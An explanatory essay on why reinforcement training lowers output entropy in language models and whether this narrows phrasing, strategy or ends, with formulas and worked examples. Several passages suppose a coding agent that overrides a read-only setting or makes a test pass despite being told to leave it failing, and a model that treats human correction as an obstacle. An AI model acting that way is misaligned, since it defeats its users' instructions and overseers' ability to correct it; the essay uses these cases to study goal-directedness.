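# Whether entropy collapse in reinforcement-trained language models narrows phrasing, strategy or ends

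## Reinforcement training, output entropy and the question

Reinforcement learning is the part of a language model's training in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. It also tends to make their output less varied, so that a hundred answers to the same question resemble one another more than they did before. Researchers track this change with entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and call a large fall to a low level entropy collapse. It is harder to tell what has become less varied, which could be the wording of the answers, the methods that lead to them, or the outcomes toward which the model's behaviour tends.

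### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. Because each prediction depends on the tokens already drawn, one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

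In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-service system whose next token must be one of four actions. The model's scores are 2.5 for looking up the order (a probability of about 0.64), 1.35 for escalating the case (0.20), 1.0 for asking a clarifying question (0.14) and −1.0 for denying the request (0.02). With the same model and the same request, most runs start by looking up the order, but more than a third start some other way.

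Whoever runs the model can reshape the distribution with a setting called temperature, written T, which divides every score before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ its probability. At T = 1 the distribution stays as the model computed it. A lower temperature piles probability onto the top-scoring token, and as T approaches zero the program picks that token every time. A higher temperature spreads the probability out.

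Entropy puts a number on this spread. For probabilities pᵢ it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and with the logarithm taken to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely options have 2 bits. The toy distribution falls between these, and the temperature moves it up and down:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny | Entropy (bits) |
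|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

Looking up the order ranks first in every row and denying the request ranks last, because temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates. Training can change the ranking because it alters the scores themselves. So a model whose entropy has fallen during training may differ a good deal from the earlier model sampled at a low temperature, even if the two have the same entropy.

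### The stages of training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

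Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, token by token, under the same prediction objective as before. SFT turns a model that continues text into one that answers.

Preference training teaches a language model from people's judgements of which of two whole answers to a prompt is better, instead of giving it an answer to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to score any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training the language model too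 hard against it produces answers that score well but read badly. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the output distribution of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage. A larger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to raise its score.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for programming, it runs the code against tests. Lambert dates the name to the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, which used about a million supervised fine-tuning examples, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand RLVR prompts. DeepSeek-R1, which made the method famous, used far more reinforcement learning, at 147,000 GPU-hours, but this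 was still small compared with the 2.8 million used for its base model.

Leading models now pass through many rounds of all these stages, which makes it hard to trace a loss of variety to any one of them. Some researchers avoid this problem by applying RLVR directly to a base model. For mathematics, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions given RLVR without prior fine-tuning. For programming and visual problems, they followed common practice and started from models that already had some post-training.

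### One step of GRPO

Much of the research on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

Suppose the prompt is a competition problem with a known numerical answer. The current policy samples a group of answers, say eight. (The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 for each question, and scored them with a learned reward model.) In the RLVR version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if its result matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Say two of the eight are right. The average reward is then 0.25, and each answer receives an advantage, meaning the distance of its reward from the group average in units of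 the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that had no effect on whether it was right. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones. A clipping rule limits the size of the change. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20 percent, in the direction given by its advantage, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Many versions also add a KL penalty.

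If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem's rewards on that step.

The checker scores only the result, so two correct solutions earn the same reward whether they match word for word or use different branches of mathematics. Some runs also reward format, so that the model sets its final answer apart from its reasoning. No part of the reward depends on how varied the solutions are.

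### Token entropy and entropy collapse

At each position in an answer, the model's distribution over the next token has an entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the standard summary, which averages this entropy over all positions in an answer, then over sampled answers and over prompts. The result is called token entropy, or policy entropy in some papers. Papers often use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The name "token entropy" is slightly misleading because, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out, the entropy belongs to the distribution at a position, not to the token sampled from it. For example, the word "therefore" can be nearly certain at one point in a proof and one of a dozen plausible options at another.

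Entropy collapse is a large drop in token entropy to a low level during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe it as the concentration of probability on a small part of the vocabulary. They also raise the common concern that once a model stops trying unlikely continuations, it will not discover new lines of reasoning, and its training may settle early on a mediocre solution.

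Token entropy averaged over positions doesn't show which choices have disappeared. Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution in which every token is certain except one, where it is evenly split between "so" and "thus". That choice carries 1 bit, so the average is 0.005 bits per token. The average is the same for a model that is instead evenly split between a proof by induction and an equally long proof by contradiction, with every later token determined by that choice, even though only this second model varies its proof strategy.

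### Pass@k

Researchers usually measure a model's skill as the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over a set of problems. A problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts adds barely more to this average than a problem it never solves. Pass@k separates the two by measuring the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is therefore the ordinary single-attempt accuracy.

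Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure for Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python programs. Codex solved 28.8 percent of their 164 problems with one attempt each, and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Taking exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

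1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n would all be wrong. Averaging the result over the problems gives pass@k.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose model A solves one problem on every attempt and another on none, while model B solves each of the two on 10 percent of its attempts. On a single attempt, A's expected score is 50 percent and B's is 10. With more attempts, A's score stays at 50 percent, but B's expected score after k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which passes 50 percent at the seventh attempt and 99 percent at the forty-fourth. A is the better choice for someone who needs one answer now, but B's curve is more informative about which problems a model can solve at all, which is why Yue and colleagues brought the measure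 from programming to the study of reasoning.

Pass@k assumes that something can recognize the correct answer among the k samples, which a test suite can do but an ordinary user often can't. In mathematics, a large k also makes it more likely that a lucky guess will count as a success, when bad reasoning produces the right number. The score also depends on temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples help more when only one of them has to succeed.

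### What might have narrowed

Two observations raise the question. The first is a loss of variety, which early reports on RLHF models called mode collapse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists low entropy of the output distribution among the known traits of RLHF models, and Jin and colleagues found that lower-entropy models also gave less diverse responses under RLVR. The second comes from pass@k results. Yue and colleagues reported that RLVR-trained models beat their base models at small k, but that the base models overtook them at large k, much as B overtakes A. The two observations may well be connected, but neither implies the other. For example, a model's prose could become much less varied while the model could still solve every problem it could solve before.

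Entropy collapse may mean that a model's phrasing, strategy or ends have narrowed. If its phrasing has narrowed, the model words and lays out its answers in fewer ways, but its methods are as varied as before. If its strategy has narrowed, it uses fewer methods to reach its answers, however it words them. If its ends have narrowed, it now keeps bringing about some outcome by changing its means when circumstances change.

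Entropy collapse could narrow a model's phrasing, strategy, ends or any mixture of the three, and the mixture matters for judging whether reinforcement learning turns text predictors into goal-directed systems. Narrower phrasing mainly makes the output monotonous. Narrower strategy is more serious for anyone who relies on repeated sampling to solve hard problems, and it may leave a model stuck when its usual method fails. Narrower ends would be an AI safety concern. A system that keeps pursuing an outcome and finds a new route when the old one is blocked might treat a human correction as another obstacle, and its developers would need to know which outcome it was pursuing.

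*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the standard mathematical description of the training, in which the model is an agent, each token is an action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. Maximizing expected reward is the goal of the search, and the resulting policy could have an objective of its own or just a large stock of habits that happened to score well. Both kinds of policy could have the same low entropy, so low entropy alone does not show that the model's ends have narrowed, although the mathematics can make that reading attractive.

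## Phrasing, strategy and end as three separate things

Suppose a model has to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11. It can rewrite the expression as (x − 3)² + 2, which is never less than 2. It can also take the derivative, 2x − 6, find that it is zero at x = 3, and substitute 3 back into the expression. These are different strategies. Each can be written up in many ways, in one line or ten, with "so" or "hence" before the last step, and those versions differ only in phrasing.

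A strategy is the method that leads to the answer. Phrasing is whatever can change while the method stays the same, including wording, notation, layout and order of exposition. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, for example if one uses coordinates and the other classical geometry. Textual similarity is a poor guide to whether two solutions share a strategy. In one of their examples, solutions A and B both use the discriminant of a quadratic but do the algebra differently, while solution C uses another method in notation close to B's. Standard measures of textual difference put A and B further apart than B and C.

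*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) makes much the same distinction in its instructions to a judging model. Under these instructions, a solution is a distinct approach if it uses a different algorithm, proof strategy or case analysis, but not if it only renames variables, adds explanation or introduces a small bug into the same method. Human and model judges still disagree about some pairs of solutions.

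### Splitting the entropy of an answer

Write x for the prompt, Y for the complete answer and S for its strategy. The entropy of the answer splits in two:

H(Y|x) = H(S|x) + H(Y|S,x)

The bar means "given". H(S|x) is the strategy entropy, the uncertainty about which method the model will use on this prompt. H(Y|S,x) is the phrasing entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the exact text once the method is known. It is an average over the methods, weighted by how often the model uses each.

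This is the chain rule of information theory, which gives the same total uncertainty about the answer Y and the strategy S whichever is learned first. Learning the answer first gives H(Y|x) + H(S|Y,x), and learning the strategy first gives H(S|x) + H(Y|S,x). H(S|Y,x) is zero if the full text of an answer settles which method it uses. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, apply the rule to correct answers with valid reasoning, and also cover the case where the text does not settle the method. H(S|Y,x) is then above zero and must be subtracted from the right-hand side, as when the labels come from a judge that may label the same text differently on two occasions.

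Now take a base model that has four equally likely strategies for some problem and eight equally likely phrasings of each. That makes 32 equally likely answers, or 5 bits. Compare two models that came out of different training runs:

| Model | Strategies | Phrasings of each | Strategy entropy (bits) | Phrasing entropy (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
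| One-wording model | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One-method model | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both trained models have lost 3 bits of entropy. If every answer is 200 tokens long, entropy per token has fallen from 0.025 to 0.01 bits in both, so their entropy curves would end at the same point even though the models have narrowed in opposite ways. The one-wording model still uses all four methods but has lost all its variety of phrasing, while the one-method model has kept most of that variety and lost three of the methods.

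The difference shows up on a harder problem where only one of the four methods works and nobody knows in advance which. If the one-wording model still uses each method a quarter of the time, ten attempts have a 94 percent chance of including the right method. The one-method model succeeds if its single method is the right one. Otherwise all its attempts fail, even though it uses four different wordings.

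The split between strategy and phrasing depends on how finely the judge divides methods. If a stricter judge counts the four strategies as two, each with a variant, the base model's 5 bits divide into 1 of strategy and 4 of phrasing, and the one-wording model's 2 bits divide into 1 of each, with both totals unchanged. So a figure for strategy entropy means little without the rule for counting strategies, and comparing a model before and after training requires the same rule both times.

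Real models also rarely drop a strategy altogether, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities almost never yields an exact zero. For this reason, Yu and colleagues define the collapse of solution strategies as a concentration of probability, which does not require any strategy to become impossible. If a model uses one strategy 97 percent of the time and three others 1 percent each, its strategy entropy is 0.24 bits, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely strategies (2 raised to the power 0.24). Yet a hundred samples still have a 63 percent chance of including any particular rare strategy.

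### Other things that move the total

The same fall from 5 bits to 2 can happen without any loss of variety among correct answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, so the uncertainty over whether an answer is right contributes 1 bit. Suppose also that its correct answers have 2 bits of entropy and its wrong answers have 6, because there are more ways to be wrong. The total is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 bits. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, the total falls to 2 bits.

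The numbers are invented, but the assumption about wrong answers has some support. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six RLVR algorithms, and in all 12 resulting models token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. It was also higher when they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, though the difference was clear in only 10 of the 12. They trained each model only once, and all the models belong to one family. One of the algorithms drove token entropy close to zero early in training, but its two models still improved at solving problems on a single attempt. They solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of standard mathematics problems, against 49 and 36 percent for their base models.

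Average token entropy also depends on the length of the solution. Two bits of uncertainty about the whole answer average 0.01 bits per token in a 200-token solution and 0.0025 in an 800-token one. A model that learns to write longer solutions can therefore show a fourfold drop in token entropy while the number of different solutions stays the same.

One might hope to separate phrasing from strategy token by token, by treating words like "wait" and "thus" as phrasing and the rest as content. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, work out the arithmetic. If g is the probability that the next token is a connective or a piece of formatting, the entropy at that position is exactly

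H = H(g) + g · H(connectives) + (1 − g) · H(content)

where H(g) is the uncertainty about which of the two kinds comes next, and the other terms measure the uncertainty within each kind. In an example they construct, one position falls between two thoughts. The model might or might not insert a connective there, and several would do, but the substance of what comes next is nearly settled, with a content entropy of 0.08 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At another position, in the middle of a calculation, the content entropy is 1.34 nats. Total entropy ranks the first position higher. A reward for format could lower the total by settling questions of the first kind, with the model's exploration of content untouched.

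Choosing a connective can also be a choice of strategy, as when "Wait" opens a second attempt by another method. Papamichalis and Ruane checked for this in a reasoning model by measuring how much the choice of connective reveals about the first content word after it, and found 0.81 nats, well above zero. Their formula is correct for any sorting of the vocabulary, but no sorting separates phrasing from strategy, because that difference is a property of whole answers.

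### Outcomes and ends

Answers can also be grouped by the conclusion they reach. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, reduces it to 0.33 nats, and the difference is the uncertainty about phrasing.

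Outcome entropy generalizes this. It is the uncertainty over the kind of result the model reaches, ignoring the route. For a factual question the result is the fact given. For a game it is a win, loss or draw, and for a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) it might be whether the tests pass. If O stands for the outcome, and the full text Y settles both outcome and strategy, the chain rule gives three terms:

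H(Y|x) = H(O|x) + H(S|O,x) + H(Y|S,O,x)

Every term in the sum describes the model's behaviour on a single prompt x. An end shows in how the model adapts its means when circumstances change, and changing the circumstances changes x. The first term therefore does not measure how far the model's ends have narrowed.

Suppose two coding agents are asked to make a failing test pass, and both assign the same probability to every possible answer to that prompt. Any entropy computed on the prompt is then the same for both. Both nearly always edit a certain configuration file. When the file is made read-only, one agent keeps trying the same edit, while the other overrides the setting from the command line and the test passes. The second agent was working toward a passing test in a sense that the first was not, and no measurement on the original prompt could have shown this difference.

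### Fixed ends and varying means

William James used the test in this example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. With nothing in the way, Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as the filings move toward the magnet, and the two kinds of motion look the same. If someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against it forever and never pass around its edge. But if someone puts a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

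James took the choice of means as the mark of a mind, but we can use the test without accepting that conclusion. One of his examples is a headless frog. Acid on its right knee makes it wipe the spot with its right foot, and if an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists inferred that the spinal cord acts with a purpose, but James declined to judge their argument. We can likewise test whether a language model takes another route without first deciding whether it wants anything.

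*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without reference to minds. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting conditions toward a much smaller set of target states, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest case is a program that computes the square root of 2 by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference. This program can recover only from some changes, since replacing the guess with a negative number sends it to −1.414.

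On Flint's account the property comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point and recovers from a push, but a barrier on the slope stops it. If a robot has the task of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball gets past the barrier too. A satellite nudged out of its orbit has no tendency to return, so it doesn't meet the definition. Flint's test lists the disturbances a system can absorb, whereas James's sorts things into two classes. The list suits language models better, and a claim that a model has a certain end should include which obstacles the model gets around.

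Flint also asks how easily a system can acquire a different target. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot to a new location, but no comparably small change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Language models are very easy to redirect, since the prompt can ask for the largest value instead of the smallest. The target then belongs to the model and its prompt together. Training has given the model an end of its own only if the model still produces the outcome under prompts that do not ask for it.

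### A chess player, a printing program and a habit

A strong chess player facing a weak one may have many good moves that all lead to a win. A reader's comment beneath *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) uses this case to argue that next-token entropy can miss the kind of narrowing that matters. Suppose the player chooses among three equally good moves on each of 30 turns and wins 99 percent of the time. The moves have about 48 bits of entropy, while the outcome has 0.08. Yudkowsky similarly observes in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that someone who knows what Garry Kasparov is trying to do can predict the result of his game without being able to predict his moves.

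Chess also includes the obstacle test, because the opponent tries to block the player's plans every turn. A player who keeps winning against unfamiliar replies is changing the means to reach a fixed end. So a model can have an end while its entropy is high.

However, reaching the same outcome by varied paths does not prove that a system has an end. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a pinball machine, where the ball takes an unpredictable path but always reaches the bottom. According to the comment, the probabilities of each bounce are enough to predict this, but the probabilities of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict his win without knowing that he is trying to win. This overstates the difference, because a complete table of his move probabilities in every possible position would also determine the result. But nobody has such a table, and knowing his end allows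 predictions about positions that no one has observed. The pinball has no end that would lead it to another route, so if the machine's exit is sealed, it stops there.

A program that always prints the same line is at the other extreme. Its phrasing entropy, strategy entropy and outcome entropy are all zero, whatever the user types. The program still has no end under the definition, which requires a change of means, because it has only one means of printing the line. If someone deletes the print statement, nothing else in the program changes to bring the line back. If an end were just an outcome that recurs across prompts, this program's end would be as fixed as an end can be.

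A routine that normally works is the easiest to mistake for an end. Suppose an agent installs a software package with the same command every time. While the server is up, the command works, and an observer might conclude that getting the package is the agent's end. Then the server goes down for good, and the agent repeats the old command even though a second server has the same package. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a related test that psychologists use on animals. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place with little further training, that is evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, it has a habit. Abel and Ho regard the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge about the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

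An agent that fails to find another route may be unable to use one, so a fair test uses an alternative that the model can carry out when asked directly. An agent that does find another route may have learned "if the first server fails, try the second" as a habit. Getting around an obstacle that was absent from training is therefore stronger evidence that the agent is pursuing an end than getting around a familiar one.

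### What each reading predicts

Three interventions help distinguish the readings. The experimenter can reword the prompt without changing the problem, block a method the model usually uses, or change what the model believes, for example by telling it that the package has moved or that someone has already installed it.

| Intervention | Phrasing has narrowed | Strategy has narrowed | The model has a fixed end |
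|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | Answers keep a uniform style, and methods stay varied | The same method recurs under most wordings | The same outcome recurs, perhaps by different methods |
| Block a usual method | Other methods already in use take over, and accuracy falls little | Accuracy falls, or the model uses the blocked method anyway | The model finds another route to the same outcome, possibly a new one |
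| Change what the model believes | Methods adjust to the new fact, in the same style as before | The model keeps to its method even where the new fact makes it useless | Behaviour changes in whatever way now serves the outcome, and stops if the outcome is already secure |

The columns can all apply to the same model. It might write in one style, use one method by default and still find another method when the first fails.

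Blocking a method is the easiest of the three to misread, because a model with many methods and a model with a fixed end will both switch. If the prompt asks for a solution without calculus and the model uses algebra, it may only be following the instruction. We can tell the two apart when the instructions conflict with the end the model might have. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to leave a test failing and makes the file it usually edits read-only. An agent with many methods and no end of its own leaves the test alone. An agent with a fixed habit may try the usual edit repeatedly. An agent for which passing tests is an end looks for another way to make the test pass.

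## Why reinforcement training lowers entropy

Entropy falls fast and early when developers run RLVR without any measure to maintain it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems for 2,400 updates, with no KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the fall in token entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. Entropy can also fall this way in agents that use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

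The shared timing makes it look as if models pay for accuracy with entropy. Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the exchange,

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Accuracy can rise no higher than b − a on this curve, which it reaches when entropy hits zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the final score to within about half a percentage point in mathematics and two points in programming. It fits very well, but nobody was controlling entropy in those runs, so it can't show that accuracy depends on the fall.

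### How one update changes entropy

Suppose three tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If training raises the probability of the first, the distribution becomes more lopsided and entropy falls. If training raises the third, the distribution evens out and entropy rises. The effect of a reward therefore depends on how likely the rewarded token already was. For a small update, Cui and colleagues give the change as

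ΔH ≈ −Cov(log pₐ, Δzₐ)

where pₐ is the probability of token a and Δzₐ is the change in its score. The covariance weights each token by its current probability. It is positive when the scores of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones.

The training algorithm determines how rewards change the scores. Under an algorithm called natural policy gradient, each score changes by the step size η times the token's advantage Aₐ, which gives the best-known form of the result:

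ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log pₐ, Aₐ)

Developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it needs too much computation. GRPO is based on the ordinary policy gradient, where the change in a token's score is also multiplied by the token's probability, so the second term in the covariance becomes pₐAₐ.

In the three-token example, let the first token earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. The expected reward is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Their covariance with the log-probabilities is 0.31, and entropy changes by about −0.31η. If only the third token earns the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.15, and entropy changes by about +0.15η. A natural policy gradient step with η = 0.5 gives:

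| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After rewarding the first | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| After rewarding the third | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

The ordinary policy gradient gives smaller changes with the same signs, about −0.10η and +0.03η.

The rise in the last row would be temporary, because steadily rewarding a single choice eventually leads to low entropy, whatever the starting probabilities. If training keeps rewarding the third token in this way, entropy rises until that token's probability reaches about 0.37, then falls toward zero as the probability approaches 1.

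Both versions of the result hold only for small updates and assume a "tabular" policy, in which every token in every context has its own adjustable score. In a language model, all contexts share the same parameters, so raising the probability of "hence" in one proof also changes it in others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a version without the tabular assumption in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. It has the same structure, with added weights for how much an update to one token also affects another.

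Cui and colleagues checked their result on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single action. The covariance and the step-by-step fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large at the start of training and smaller later. This is good evidence that the approximation gives the correct direction and timing of entropy changes in a real network, but it doesn't establish that the approximation gives their exact size.

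### Why likely answers tend to earn the reward

The formula allows entropy to rise, but it usually falls because base models tend to be right when they are confident, which keeps the covariance positive. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's most likely answer was usually correct, and smaller on hard ones. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that a model whose confidence already tracks correctness will lose entropy even if every update uses fresh samples.

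Sampling strengthens the effect. A method that the model uses 1 percent of the time appears in fewer than 8 percent of groups of eight answers, and a method that is never sampled earns no reward. When another method succeeds, the update raises that method's probability and makes the missing one even less likely to appear in the next group. *What Broke & Why* describes this as a feedback loop that ends in collapse.

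A small number of tokens accounts for most of the covariance. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 percent. Cui and colleagues used this to control entropy by intervening on very few tokens. One of their methods, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, which were 2 in every 1,000 for this model and 2 in every 10,000 for the 32-billion-parameter version. It kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level where the ordinary run flattened out. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for the smaller model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for the larger.

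These few tokens could be choices of wording or of method. Papamichalis and Ruane show that the covariance splits exactly into the same parts as the entropy, so a fall in total entropy could come from connectives and formatting, from content, or from the choice between the two.

### The distribution that training aims at

The covariance describes a single training step. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training solved its objective perfectly with no KL penalty, the model would become a degenerate distribution, with all its probability on whatever scores highest.

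With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a complete answer, R(y) is its reward, π_ref is the reference model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to ask when the optimum is varied. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. RLVR normally gives every correct answer the same reward, so if the reference model gives one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the optimum does too, whatever the value of β. With a weak penalty, the optimum has lower entropy because nearly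 all the wrong answers are gone, but the correct answers keep their original proportions and so stay as varied as before.

Probability can still concentrate in one region if the reference model already favored it. If 90 percent of that model's correct answers use one method, so do 90 percent of the correct answers at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as mode collapse, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all its high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, the reference model had already collapsed before reinforcement learning. The objective keeps the variety that model had among its correct answers without adding to it.

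Even very small differences in reward destroy variety. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. This matters most for RLHF, because a learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, but a format bonus can have the same effect in RLVR.

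Training can also lose variety that the optimum would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. They tried a range of penalties and random seeds, and all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number. It was usually 1, which the base model favoured, but sometimes 2. The optimum would preserve the base model's odds, so it can't explain why a run would end on the less likely number.

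The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each option's advantage by its probability, which probably explains part of this. As Papamichalis and Ruane note, when two options have the same advantage, the score of the more likely one changes more. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.2, another with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.7. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.7, but the score of the first initially rises twice as fast. If we follow this update in very small steps, with no KL penalty, until the wrong answer is down to 1 percent, the correct answers end at 0.92 and 0.07. Their odds have gone from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, although both earn the same reward. Natural policy gradient would have kept the odds at 2 to 1. Real training also involves clipping, shared parameters and random samples, so it follows neither rule exactly, and chance in early sampling could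 lead a run to favor the rarer answer.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues also propose raising the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference model by just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. On the task with two numbers, many runs with this correction produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The correction uses the probability of the full text, so unlike rewards for varied methods, it doesn't distinguish a rare wording of a common method from a rare method.

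### How a small majority becomes almost everyone

In RLHF the rewards come from people's comparisons, and people disagree. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the share of raters who prefer one answer into a difference in reward. If a share p prefers answer y to answer y′, the difference is log(p/(1−p)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the formula for the optimum. When the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the odds in favour of y become

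(p/(1−p))^(1/β)

With a 60 percent majority, p/(1−p) is 1.5. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 98.3 percent of the time. With a 55 percent majority it gives that answer 88 percent of the time, and with an 80 percent majority, 99.9999 percent. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so β = 0.1 produces the mildest effect in that range.

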